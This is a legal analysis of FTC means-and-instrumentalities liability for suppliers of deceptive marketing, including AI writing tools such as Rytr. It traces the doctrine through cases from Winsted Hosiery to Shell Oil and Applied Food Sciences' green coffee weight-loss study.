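# Means-and-instrumentalities liability for AI writing tools that produce deceptive health marketing

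## False health claims in US law and who answers for them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States, and much of its work is stopping businesses from deceiving their customers. It usually acts against the company that sells the product. Under the doctrine of means-and-instrumentalities liability, it can also act against a company that gives others the means to deceive consumers, even if that company never communicates with consumers itself. In 2024 the FTC applied the doctrine to Rytr, an AI service that wrote product reviews on request, but in December 2025 it cancelled the order that had settled the case. It is therefore unsettled how far the doctrine applies to AI systems that write advertising.

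Health marketing is a useful field for examining the question because it has strict rules and many cases. Between 1998 and 2022, the FTC settled or litigated more than 200 cases over claims for supplements and other health products, according to the FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), the agency's current manual for advertisers.

### Deception and false advertising

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Act does not define deception for this purpose, so the Commission set out a test in a policy statement of 1983. The test has three elements:

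- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC has found this in false oral and written statements, and also in the sale of defective products without adequate disclosure.
- The consumer whom it is likely to mislead must be one acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from the standpoint of that group. Terminally ill people, for example, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure.
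- The representation, omission or practice must be material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive, so a seller who sincerely believes in a worthless remedy can still violate Section 5. The FTC also does not have to prove actual injury, as FTC staff member Lesley Fair (2019) explains in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*.

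Unfairness is a separate ground for liability. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC seldom needs this ground against the seller of a falsely advertised supplement, because the advertisement is already deceptive. Unfairness matters more when the defendant made a tool but made no claim about any health product.

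Section 12 of the Act makes it unlawful to disseminate, or cause to be disseminated, a false advertisement for foods, drugs, devices, services or cosmetics. Section 15 defines a false advertisement as one that is misleading in a material respect. The FTC commonly pleads Sections 5 and 12 together in health cases.

### The evidence a seller must hold

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making an objective claim. A seller who advertises first and looks for studies afterwards has broken the law, even if the studies support the claim. How much evidence the FTC expects depends on the product, the claim, the harm a false claim would cause, the cost of research and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

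Advertisers must support health claims with competent and reliable scientific evidence. The FTC defines this as tests or studies that experts in the relevant condition have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. The research must also hold up against the whole body of evidence on the subject. Customer testimonials are never enough, even when honest, because people may feel better for reasons unrelated to the product. Animal and test-tube studies are not enough without confirmation in humans.

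An example in the guidance shows how demanding this is. A company tests a protein shake on 200 people with osteoarthritis in a 90-day, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial. Those who drink the shake improve significantly from the start of the trial, but the placebo group improves too, and the difference between the groups is not significant. The company therefore cannot advertise relief. It also cannot advertise a benefit among patients with the mildest disease if it found that benefit by searching the data afterwards.

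Lawyers dispute how often the FTC may require randomized trials. FTC staff wrote in their 2022 guidance that claims of health benefits will need them "as a general matter". The law firm Kelley Drye objected in *Misguided* that the 1998 edition had only described such trials as the most reliable form of evidence. Another firm, Keller and Heckman, cites a ruling in which a court sided with Bayer against an FTC expert's demand for a randomized, placebo-controlled trial of the full product. FTC staff say in the guidance that the Bayer case concerned only the narrow question of whether the company had violated an existing consent decree. The agency has also softened its position somewhat, stating that not every health claim requires a clinical trial (NutraIngredients-USA, *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance*, 2023).

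This dispute matters mainly for milder claims about general health and has little bearing on claims to treat disease. In *POM Wonderful* (2015), a case about pomegranate products, a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's requirement of randomized trials for claims about treating or preventing disease, but rejected its demand for two.

### Cure claims and function claims

The FTC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both police false health claims. Under a 1971 agreement, the FDA has primary responsibility for labels, package inserts and other point-of-sale material, and the FTC has primary responsibility for advertising. Both agencies cover web pages where customers can order a supplement.

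FDA law treats function claims and cure claims differently. Since the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a supplement label may, without FDA approval, describe how an ingredient affects the normal structure or function of the body. The FDA's *Structure/Function Claims* gives the example "calcium builds strong bones". The manufacturer must have substantiation for such a function claim, notify the FDA within 30 days of marketing the product with the claim, and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to treat any disease. A cure claim is a statement that a product treats, cures or prevents a disease. With few exceptions, it legally makes the product a drug, and selling a new drug without FDA approval is illegal.

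With adequate evidence and the disclaimer, a seller of turmeric capsules may write "Turmeric helps support healthy joints" but not "Turmeric relieves the pain and stiffness of arthritis." The second claim uses almost the same words as an example of a disease claim in the FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002).

A marketing claim can make a product an unapproved drug without naming a disease, because the FDA also looks for characteristic symptoms. The FDA's *Supersmart USA, LLC MARCS-CMS 706566* (2026), a warning letter to a supplement seller in Miami, lists "Designed to reduce joint pain and inflammation" among the claims that made a product an unapproved drug. The FDA also considers claims made outside the product page. Two days later, in *Intelligent Remedies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 681941* (2026), the agency treated a company's blog post about turmeric, cancer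 and depression as evidence of the intended use of its product "Curecumin".

The FTC evaluates every health claim in the same two steps, without using the distinction. It works out what consumers will understand from the whole advertisement, then checks the evidence for that message. Staff illustrate the first step with an imaginary ointment, "Arthricure", whose advertisement promises only to maintain "joint health and mobility" but shows an elderly woman with a walker and then shows her dancing. Consumers would probably take this as a promise of dramatic relief from arthritis, so the seller must have proof of that. Adding the supplement disclaimer would not help, because a disclaimer cannot undo a claim it contradicts.

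A seller with excellent trials showing that turmeric relieves arthritis could satisfy the FTC and still violate the law the FDA enforces by selling an unapproved drug. Whether a sentence is lawful also depends on the seller's evidence and the surrounding page, as well as the wording. "Helps support healthy joints" is deceptive if the seller has no evidence for it, or if the rest of the page suggests that the product treats arthritis. A human copywriter or AI writing tool may not have access to the evidence or the page.

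### Homeopathic products

Homeopathic remedies contain tiny doses of substances that, in larger doses, produce the patient's symptoms in healthy people. Many are so dilute that none of the original substance can be detected. In 1988 the FDA began to let companies sell over-the-counter homeopathic products for minor conditions without showing that they worked, and for decades the FTC rarely challenged the advertising.

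The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Marketing Claims for OTC Homeopathic Drugs* (2016) confirmed that these products must meet the same standard of evidence as other drugs. The great majority have no valid studies to support them, so an unqualified claim that one of them relieves a symptom is likely to be misleading.

The Commission lets a seller advertise a product for an unproven use only if the advertisement effectively tells consumers that there is no scientific evidence that the product works, and that the claim rests only on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts do not accept. The Commission doubts that many advertisements will do this effectively. The disclosure must be close to the claim or part of it, and an enthusiastic testimonial can negate it. Stating only that the FDA has not evaluated the product is not enough.

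The policy covers only conditions that pass with or without treatment. For serious diseases, the FTC's guidance is that marketers should not make claims based on traditional use, even carefully qualified ones, because a patient might give up an effective treatment.

The FDA still treats homeopathic drugs as unapproved new drugs. Science-Based Medicine describes the agency's 2022 policy as enforcement discretion, meaning that the FDA chooses which of these products to pursue. After a court ruling in July 2025, the lawyers Claud and van Laack (2025) wrote in *Court Decision Dilutes Hopes of Homeopathic Industry for New Regulatory Pathways* that the industry's regulatory path was less clear than ever.

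### From ingredient supplier to consumer

Several businesses may contribute to one health claim. For example, an ingredient supplier sells turmeric extract, sometimes with a study of its benefits, to a company that markets it in capsules. That company, the seller, chooses the brand and the message. A copywriter, either an employee or someone at an agency, drafts the text, increasingly with an AI tool. An advertising network then shows the text to consumers, who pay the seller.

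The FTC normally sues the seller, often together with the owners or officers who controlled the marketing. When the facts allowed, it has also sued others involved in the marketing. FTC staff cite cases against an advertising agency, an infomercial producer, an expert who endorsed a product and an affiliate network, which recruits and pays outside marketers to bring in customers.

FTC staff have described this wider responsibility in different terms. The 1998 guide, *Dietary Supplements*, placed a duty on everyone who takes part "directly or indirectly" in marketing. The 2022 guidance refers to those who participate directly or have authority to control the marketing. Neither document has the force of law, but the newer wording fits a distant supplier less easily.

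Direct liability is liability for one's own violation of the law. Secondary liability is liability for helping someone else violate it, as in aiding and abetting. Section 5 contains no aiding-and-abetting clause, so to hold a supplier liable under Section 5, the FTC has to show that the supplier itself committed an unfair or deceptive practice.

Means-and-instrumentalities liability is the FTC's main way of holding a company liable for deception when the company does not address consumers itself. Under this theory, a business deceives the public when it gives a seller the means to mislead buyers, even if the seller knows the truth. This is formally direct liability because supplying the means is itself the violation, but it can come close to liability for assisting the seller, particularly if what the business supplies also has honest uses. The doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court decision.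 In the Rytr case, the commissioners disagreed about, among other things, what a supplier must know about its customers' plans.

### What the FTC can obtain

Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company without a trial or an admission of liability. If the company contests the charges, the FTC can hear the case in its own administrative proceedings and issue a cease-and-desist order. The company can challenge that order in a federal appeals court.

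An order may extend well beyond the original misconduct. Fair describes orders, upheld in court, that covered all of a company's products after violations involving only one or a few. The FTC can also require corrective advertising, as it did when it made the maker of Listerine state that its mouthwash would not prevent colds or sore throats.

The FTC can also sue in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act, which authorizes injunctions. For about four decades, courts also ordered refunds and the surrender of profits under this section. Skechers, for example, agreed in 2012 to pay $40 million over claims that its shoes helped wearers lose weight and tone their muscles. The Supreme Court ended the practice in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans. It held unanimously that the power to seek injunctions does not include the power to obtain money,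 and so overturned an award of about $1.27 billion.

The FTC can still seek money for consumers under Section 19, but under narrower conditions. It must show that the defendant broke a specific FTC rule, or it must first win a final cease-and-desist order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second path is slow. The Commission ruled against Telebrands, the seller of an electronic abdominal belt, in 2005. An appeals court affirmed the order in 2006, and a 2009 settlement provided $7 million for consumers.

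Companies may also agree to pay as part of a settlement. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty unless the company actually knew that the FTC had already found the practice unlawful in a litigated case. Violating a final order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, so even an order that requires no payment gives the FTC considerable leverage over the company's future conduct.

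## Winsted Hosiery, Regina and Waltham Watch: three ways a supplier becomes liable

No section of the FTC Act mentions means-and-instrumentalities liability. Courts and the FTC developed it case by case from 1922, in disputes over underwear, lottery boards, vacuum cleaners and clocks. The judges did not sort these cases into types. The FTC did so a century later, when it cancelled its order against Rytr. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued in December 2025, the Commission listed "at least three" situations in which a supplier may be liable:

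- The supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it to deceive consumers.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product or service to violate Section 5.

The older decisions solidly support liability for supplying a false label or brochure, but they give much less support for liability for supplying a product with honest uses, which is the situation most likely to arise with an AI writing tool.

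### False labels

The doctrine begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922). Winsted made underwear and sold it to retailers nationwide in cartons with labels such as "Natural Merino", "Gray Wool" and "Australian Wool". None of this underwear was all wool, and some was only ten percent wool. The FTC ordered the company to stop using these words unless the label also named the other fibers or otherwise made clear that the garment was only part wool. An appeals court set the order aside, reasoning that the FTC had no right to prohibit such labels. The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting.

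Winsted's main defense was that it had not fooled its own customers, who were retailers and not the public. It argued that "merino" had meant a mixture of cotton and wool in the knitwear trade for more than half a century, so a shopkeeper who bought the cartons knew what was in them. Winsted said it was not to blame if shoppers misunderstood the word or a dishonest salesman took advantage of it.

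Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, accepted only part of this account. He agreed that most dealers had stopped taking such labels at face value. But the FTC had found that a substantial part of the public understood the words to mean all wool, and that some retail buyers and salespeople made the same mistake. The Court also found that the deception came mainly from the words on the labels, not from dishonesty by retailers.

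The Court then held that the label would be unlawful even if it deceived no dealer. Shoppers were still buying cotton as wool, which the public had an interest in stopping, and honest manufacturers were losing sales. The retailer's knowledge does not reduce these harms, because a retailer who knows the truth can use the false label to sell more of the mislabeled goods. Brandeis added that the law of unfair competition had long treated a person who furnishes another with "the means of consummating a fraud" as a wrongdoer.

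Later courts built the doctrine on that sentence, although Winsted was not strictly a deception case. In 1922 Section 5 prohibited only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in 1938. Ferguson notes this difference in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which he wrote in the Rytr case before he became FTC chairman, but he does not dispute that the principle carried over.

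The same rule applied to a supplier of fake art. In June 1989, the FTC sued Magui Publishers and its owner, accusing them of producing and selling at least 22,000 fraudulent prints attributed to well-known artists, especially Salvador Dalí (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The company supplied galleries with signed prints, certificates and brochures, which the galleries passed on to buyers. An FTC lawyer told the newspaper that art dealers were hard to prosecute because they often showed that they had relied on their suppliers. Unlike most of the knitwear dealers, who knew the truth, art dealers often said they did not, but the supplier was liable in both cases. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment against Magui in 1993.

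### Punchboards

The largest group of early cases concerned punchboards, which have rows of holes that each hide a slip of paper. A customer paid to punch out a slip, and the number on it determined the price or the prize. Courts had held that selling merchandise by lottery was contrary to public policy and violated Section 5. The FTC often pursued the companies that sold the boards instead of the shopkeepers who ran the games.

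In *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), the suppliers argued that they sold only boards, and that selling a board was neither unfair nor deceptive apart from the merchandise that someone else later sold with it. The court found that an earlier decision had already answered this argument, because the FTC had the power to eradicate merchandising by gambling.

Gellman Brothers, a Minneapolis wholesaler, also argued that it did not know what its customers would do with its boards. In *Gellman v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Vogel (1961) did not believe this, because the company's catalog advertised "merchandise boards" and one board, "Getzum Smokes", awarded packs of cigarettes. He also held that the company's knowledge was in any case "without significance". When the company complained that the FTC had evidence of only four customers giving away prizes, Vogel replied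 that the agency did not need to prove that the boards had led to any sales.

Gellman's boards made their purpose clear, but most of the boards in *Peerless Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* were blank. Chief Judge Hastings (1960) described how customers added their own lists of winning numbers and prizes, sometimes using printed sheets that Peerless supplied. The blank boards could also have been used for games with cash prizes, and the FTC conceded that it had no authority over boards intended solely for cash games. The court upheld the order anyway, because the evidence showed that the boards were "designed and used primarily" for merchandise lotteries. A supplier can therefore be liable for a product that has other possible uses if its main use is unlawful.

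The mere possibility of misuse does not make a supplier liable. The FTC ordered the Hamilton Manufacturing Company to stop selling lottery devices that "are to be used or may be used" to sell merchandise, and the company objected to the words "may be used". In *Hamilton Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Prettyman (1952) wrote that the FTC itself argued it would be "absurd and ridiculous" to apply those words to every device that could possibly serve as a lottery. The court rewrote the order to cover only devices "designed or intended" for that purpose. Courts in six other circuits had already narrowed similar orders, either by changing the text or by interpreting it strictly.

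In its 2025 order, the FTC cites Gellman as an example of an inherently deceptive product. The description does not really fit, because punchboard players knew they were gambling. The courts objected to the lottery and did not ask whether anyone had misunderstood it. Gellman is therefore better authority for holding a supplier liable for an unfair practice than for a deceptive one. It is now harder to use even for that, because unfairness now requires substantial injury to consumers, and the punchboard courts relied on public policy.

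### False statements that sellers repeat

Regina made vacuum cleaners and floor polishers and gave its dealers a list of suggested retail prices. Retailers printed the suggested price in newspaper advertisements beside their own, usually lower price, so shoppers seemed to be getting a bargain. Regina knew retailers seldom charged the suggested price. The FTC found that the company had misrepresented the usual price of its products and had given retailers the means to do the same.

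In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), Judge Kalodner upheld the FTC's order. Regina was as responsible as the retailer for advertisements it had helped pay for. It was also liable for those it had not paid for, because it had given the retailer the price list. The FTC had to show only that deception was possible, not that Regina intended it. Regina also argued that the First Amendment protected its opinion of what its products were worth, but Kalodner answered that there was no constitutional right to distribute fictitious list prices.

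In Regina, retailers copied figures from the supplier's document into their own advertisements, so the document did not have to reach the shopper as it did in Winsted. The FTC applied the same reasoning to spoken claims in *National Housewares* (1977), when it held a company liable for telemarketing scripts and sample letters whose contents sellers repeated to consumers.

The court discussed knowledge less than later accounts of the decision suggest. The FTC's order let Regina keep issuing list prices unless it "knows or has reason to know" that they exceed the usual prices in the area. That phrase limited the order and was not part of the court's explanation of why Regina was liable, although the FTC had found that Regina did know. The court's concern for "gullible" shoppers is also dated, because a bare possibility of deceiving them would no longer be enough under the 1983 test for deception.

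Most recent cases of this kind involve pyramid schemes, in which participants make their money chiefly by recruiting others. The organizers make false promises to the people below them, who repeat the promises to new recruits. An organizer may never speak to the people who lose money. Ferguson cites six federal district court decisions between 2000 and 2023 in which the FTC used means-and-instrumentalities liability against such schemes. The theory suits them well because the organizer wrote the false claim and wanted others to spread it.

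The repeated statement must itself be deceptive. Ferguson takes this limit from *FTC v. Innovative Designs*, a 2021 appeals court decision, under which a supplier is not liable for passing on a statement that does not meet the ordinary three-part test for deception. In a health case, the FTC would first have to show that the claim in the supplier's brochure was false or lacked substantiation. If a supplier accurately summarized a good study and a seller turned the summary into a cure claim, the supplier's own statement would not be deceptive.

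### Honest products and dishonest customers

The Waltham Watch Company became liable for what a customer did with a trademark license, even though such a license is an ordinary commercial agreement that deceives nobody by itself.

The original Waltham company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, was well known for its watches and clocks but had stopped making either by 1957. That year a new company in Chicago acquired the name and trademarks. The new company never made a clock but licensed the name to David Singer, a businessman who sold clocks imported from West Germany. Under a contract of September 1959, Singer owed the company fifty cents for each clock and at least $50,000 a year.

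Singer used the name to sell distributorships. His advertisements invited the public to become local agents of a "famous 109-year firm", and representatives visited prospective buyers with business cards that read "Manufacturers since 1850". Many people paid for the right to sell the clocks, believing they were dealing with the old Massachusetts manufacturer.

Waltham pointed out that the license required Singer to get its written approval for all advertising. Judge Duffy was not persuaded in *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963). Singer's wife had testified that the couple mailed proposed advertisements to Waltham and went ahead if they heard nothing back. Waltham's officers also knew of many complaints about misrepresentation and did nothing for months. They cancelled the license more than two months after the FTC began its case, when Singer was behind on his royalties.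 Duffy concluded that the company "could not sit back and ignore the complaints" and had to accept responsibility for supplying the means of deception.

In Ferguson's reading, the license was neutral until Waltham learned about the fraud, and that knowledge made the license a means of deception. He supports this reading with comparable rules, such as the one that makes a company liable for its affiliates' deception only if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it or can control it. The FTC adopted his view of Waltham Watch in the 2025 order.

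The FTC had not presented the case that way at the time. The complaint reprinted in the FTC's *In the Matter of Waltham Watch Company et al* (1962) alleged that the name on the dial was itself misleading because, without a clear notice that the clocks came from West Germany, buyers would assume that the Massachusetts company had made them. That is a charge of false labeling, like the one against Winsted, and it does not depend on what Waltham knew about Singer's sales pitch. Duffy relied on Winsted for the governing principle. He discussed Waltham's knowledge when he rejected its arguments about the approval clause and the cancellation, but he did not say that knowledge was required.

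Even if Ferguson's reading is right, the court did not need to decide whether reason to know would have been enough, because Waltham's officers actually knew about the complaints. The decision also leaves open whether knowledge alone would be enough, because Waltham could veto the advertising and earned a royalty on every clock, and the complaints concerned one identified licensee. A later court could treat any of these three facts as essential.

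### Shell Oil and the two-car-length claim

In the Shell Oil case, the commissioners disagreed openly about how far the doctrine extends. The FTC proposed a settlement with Shell in 1999 and finalized it in 2000. Shell's chemical subsidiary made VEKTRON 3000, an ingredient for gasoline additives, and sold it to the companies behind Castrol Syntec and Slick 50. Those companies mixed it with other chemicals, in different concentrations, and sold the finished additives to drivers.

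Shell's promotional material described a test in which an engine ran for 5,000 miles on gasoline treated with VEKTRON. The car then gained 32 feet, about two car lengths, when accelerating from 15 to 70 miles per hour. But many of the finished additives were supposed to work with a single treated tank of gasoline, which lasts roughly 300 miles. Both customers still printed the 32-foot figure on their packaging. Like Shell's brochures, Castrol's advertising showed cars overtaking and merging into traffic.

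The FTC charged Castrol with deceptive advertising and Shell with supplying the means for it. According to the FTC's *Shell Oil Company, et al.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1999), the complaint against Shell covered test results as well as brochures. Shell had tested some of its customers' finished products, and the FTC alleged that it misrepresented the results to those customers as scientific proof. The settlement required Shell to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for future claims about its fuel additives and to send the complaint and order to every customer that had bought the ingredient. The FTC reported that its commissioners voted 3–1 to accept these terms.

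The majority explained its vote in the two-paragraph *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000). It relied on three facts: Shell's material contained unsubstantiated claims, its customers' advertisements repeated those claims, and Shell had encouraged and helped them to do so. The majority thought it did not matter that the customers were experienced companies that made the final decisions about their advertising, because the doctrine exists for suppliers that have no dealings with consumers and do not control what sellers tell them.

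They then stated the general rule that a company that passes on a false or misleading representation is liable if it has "knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". They called this well-settled law and cited Regina.

Regina supports the Shell majority's result better than its wording. Kalodner did not require the supplier to intend or expect anything in particular, and the phrase most like the majority's comes from the order he reviewed. The majority's rule also applies only to a supplier that passes on a misleading statement. Ferguson later quoted it to support a knowledge requirement for products with both lawful and unlawful uses, a question that Shell did not raise. The Shell rule requires the supplier of a false statement to have reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived. The 2025 order requires the supplier of an otherwise lawful product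 to have reason to know that its customer will use the product to break the law, which is much harder to prove.

Commissioner Orson Swindle cast the dissenting vote. He thought Castrol and the maker of Slick 50 had deceived consumers independently of Shell. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000) points to a condition in Shell's material that each customer "shall make its own assessment" of the ingredient's suitability. Both customers evidently understood this, because they paid Shell to test their finished products. Swindle thought it clear that none of those tests showed a significant increase in acceleration. Castrol had its own technical and advertising experts, and the FTC did not allege that Shell had approved Castrol's advertisements or helped pay for them.

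Swindle agreed with the majority that a supplier does not escape liability merely because its customer is sophisticated, but he thought the customer's expertise was still relevant to whether the customer was making its own claim or just passing on the supplier's. He found the packaging "a much closer question" because the 32-foot figure almost certainly came from Shell's test. The deciding factor for him was that Shell had told customers not to use the test result for their own products. The majority did not accept this and found no clear or conspicuous disclaimer.

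The outcome therefore depended partly on how the commissioners read Shell's brochures. The majority had the stronger legal argument about the packaging, because Shell's customers had reproduced a specific misleading number that Shell had used to promote the ingredient. Swindle's position is stronger on the rest of the advertising. Any company selling faster acceleration might show one car overtaking another, so the resemblance does not prove that Shell was the source. Because Shell settled, no court ruled on either view. Swindle ended by saying he hoped the FTC would not extend the theory to other ingredient suppliers and testing laboratories.

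### Direct or secondary liability

Swindle's dissent also raised a question about the doctrine's legal nature that remains unresolved. In his view, means-and-instrumentalities liability is a form of direct liability, and a company is directly liable only for its own misrepresentations. On this view, a company can be liable for a misrepresentation that reaches buyers through a retailer, provided it knows or should know that the statement will reach them. A company that merely helps another business make false claims of its own is, at most, an aider and abettor.

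This distinction became more important after *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994). The Supreme Court held that investors could not sue a company for aiding and abetting securities fraud under the main antifraud section of the Securities Exchange Act, because the text of that section does not cover aiding and abetting. The text of Section 5 does not cover it either, and Swindle concluded that the FTC "may well be precluded" from bringing such cases under it. However, *Central Bank* concerned private lawsuits, not a government agency enforcing its own statute.

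Courts and the FTC have described the doctrine both as direct liability and as a form of aiding and abetting. Ferguson lists several appeals court decisions from the 1940s and 1950s that called suppliers of punchboards and similar gambling equipment aiders and abettors. The FTC told Congress in 2008 that means-and-instrumentalities liability was an alternative to aiding and abetting for reaching "secondary actors". In 2024 it described the doctrine as direct liability, distinct from aiding and abetting. Ferguson thinks the liability is direct when the FTC uses the doctrine against the organizer of a pyramid scheme, but a kind of aiding and abetting when the FTC uses it against a punchboard maker.

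If a court classified a case as aiding and abetting, the FTC would need stronger evidence. A trial court in the Magui litigation set out three elements of aiding and abetting: someone else committed a violation, the defendant actually knew of the violation and of its own role in it, and the defendant gave substantial assistance. Having reason to know would not satisfy the second element. After Central Bank, the FTC might have no case at all on that theory.

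The Winsted and Regina decisions are safer from this objection than Peerless. Winsted put false words on its own cartons, and Regina compiled its own misleading price lists. Both companies made misrepresentations that retailers passed on, so both would be directly liable even under Swindle's definition. Peerless is harder to defend because the company sold mostly blank boards and customers added the unlawful part. The FTC's case is weakest against a company that supplies an honest product to a customer it knows to be dishonest, because the company has made no false statement and its conduct looks very much like assistance. The FTC recognized this ground for liability in its 2025 order without discussing Central Bank.

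Swindle took his definition from securities cases, which concern who made a misleading statement. The FTC could reasonably answer that Section 5 prohibits deceptive and unfair "acts or practices", and that supplying a product to a known fraudster can itself be a practice. Brandeis described furnishing the means of fraud as a wrong in itself, and Central Bank, a securities case, did not overrule Winsted. This argument is strongest where the supplier actually knows what the customer is doing. It is weaker where the FTC relies only on facts that should have made the supplier suspicious, because the supplier's own conduct is then harder to describe as dishonest.

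### The Impersonation Rule

The FTC had a chance to settle the knowledge question by regulation. In October 2022 it proposed a rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. One provision would also have made it unlawful to provide the means and instrumentalities for impersonation. It contained no knowledge requirement, and many commenters warned that it would impose strict liability on companies that unwittingly provided goods or services to an impostor.

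The FTC removed the provision from the final Impersonation Rule, published in March 2024, and proposed a narrower version the same day. Under that version, a company that provided goods or services would violate the rule only if it "knew or had reason to know" that they would be used for impersonation.

Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said the proposal would cover, for example, a developer whose software was designed to generate deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) of Internal Revenue Service officials, if the developer knew or should have known that scammers would use them to deceive people about their taxes. Paul Lekas, writing for a software industry association, pointed out that the tool in this example is designed for deception. It would probably be unlawful under the punchboard cases even without a knowledge requirement, so the example is little help in predicting how the proposal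 would apply to software that people mostly use honestly.

Ferguson treats the revision as an admission by the FTC that Section 5 itself requires knowledge when a product has lawful uses. That goes somewhat too far, since an agency may choose to write a rule that is narrower than its statute. Lekas goes further and describes knowledge of wrongdoing as a requirement for means-and-instrumentalities liability in general, which is inconsistent with Gellman. But when the FTC had to write the doctrine as a general rule for suppliers, it did conclude that a version without a knowledge requirement was too broad.

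The revised provision was still a proposal when Ferguson wrote his dissent in September 2024. In the set-aside order of December 2025, the FTC used nearly the same knowledge standard but cited Waltham Watch for it and did not mention the Impersonation Rule. A final rule would let the FTC get money for consumers more quickly under Section 19, but it would have little effect on health marketing, because it would cover a false cure claim only if the seller also pretended to be a government agency or another business.

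## Applied Food Sciences: an ingredient supplier and its weight-loss study

Applied Food Sciences, a company in Austin, Texas, sold an extract of green (unroasted) coffee beans to businesses that made supplements and foods. In September 2014 the FTC accused it of using a worthless weight-loss study to promote the extract to these customers, and so of giving them the means to deceive consumers. Regina faced the same kind of liability, but over price lists instead of a health claim.

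The company settled immediately without admitting or denying the charges, so no court examined the evidence. Most details about the study come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014).

### The trial in Bangalore

In 2010 Applied Food Sciences hired Mysore Nagendran, a doctor in Bangalore, India, to test the extract on 16 overweight adults. The plan was a crossover trial, in which each person would take a high dose, a low dose and a placebo for six weeks each, in random order. With a two-week break, or washout period, between treatments, the trial was to last 22 weeks. This design lets researchers compare each person's weight loss on the extract with their own weight loss on the placebo, but only if they have reliable records of who took what and when.

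According to the FTC, the records did not show this. Nagendran repeatedly altered the subjects' weights, changed the length of the trial and confused who had taken the placebo. The FTC described six versions of the results:

| Date | Version | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Internal company report on the first data | A 20-week trial, with an average loss of 14.6 pounds on the extract |
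| March 2011 | Nagendran's draft article | A 24-week trial, with final weights that differ from the published data for 11 of the 16 subjects |
| July 2011 | Revised data | A 28-week trial, with new dates and measurements |
| August 2011 | Data behind the published article | A 22-week trial, with an average loss of 7.9 pounds on the extract |
| October 2011 | Conference poster | Total weight losses that differ from the published data for 11 subjects |
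| September 2013 | Handwritten summary sheets | Final weights that differ from the published data for 12 subjects |

Nagendran could not find a publisher for his draft. Applied Food Sciences then sent it to Joe Vinson and Bryan Burnham, professors at the University of Scranton, to revise and submit. The FTC called them ghost-writers, although both put their names on the article. Neither had helped to design or run the trial. They noticed discrepancies in the data, and when Vinson asked about them, Nagendran twice sent new figures that he said corrected earlier errors. The two professors and the company accepted the last set without looking at the raw data.

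Nagendran's draft described the trial as "open labeled", which suggests subjects and staff may have known who was taking the extract. The published title described it as double-blind.

### The published figures

Vinson, Burnham and Nagendran (2012), in *Randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, linear dose, crossover study*, reported that the subjects lost an average of 17.7 pounds, or 10.5% of their body weight, in 22 weeks. Body fat fell from 28.1% to 23.7% of their weight, a relative drop of 15.8%. This figure appeared in the marketing as "16% of body fat".

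The article's tables undermine the conclusion that the extract caused these losses. On average, subjects lost 4.5 pounds on one dose and 3.4 pounds on the other, and gained 0.7 pounds on the placebo. They lost another 10.5 pounds, well over half of the total, during the two washout periods, when they were taking nothing. The six people who began on the placebo lost an average of 11.9 pounds in the two weeks after they stopped taking it, before they had taken any extract. The FTC considered such rapid weight loss without dieting extremely unusual, "if not impossible".

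The evidence on body fat was even weaker. Body fat percentage also fell significantly on the placebo, and the differences between the treatments were not significant.

The article also left out a likely cause of any real weight loss. The FTC alleged that the trial plan called for participants to burn 400 calories a day through exercise during the first two treatment periods and to eat less during the second. The agency concluded that the study either never took place or was too flawed to support any conclusion.

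Outsiders could see some of these problems. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract green coffee bean diet paper touted by Dr. Oz* (2014) notes that Scott Gavura criticized the study for Science-Based Medicine in 2012. Even if the company's customers had recognized the study's flaws, that would not have been a defense under *Winsted*.

### How the claim reached consumers

Applied Food Sciences first used the study as sales material in 2011, when it began giving existing and potential customers summaries of the trial. It later gave them the article itself and press releases. In February 2012 it announced that a randomized, double-blind trial had "proven" that the extract aided weight loss. In March it said the extract had worked in combination with controlled diet and exercise, but in May it said people in the study had lost 10% of their body weight "without changing diet or exercise".

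The company then used the material to pitch the ingredient to dozens of potential customers, and sales rose substantially. One or more customers used the same material to market products containing the extract to consumers nationwide. One or more also used it to market products containing a different green coffee extract, so the study was useful to sellers even without the ingredient it was supposed to support.

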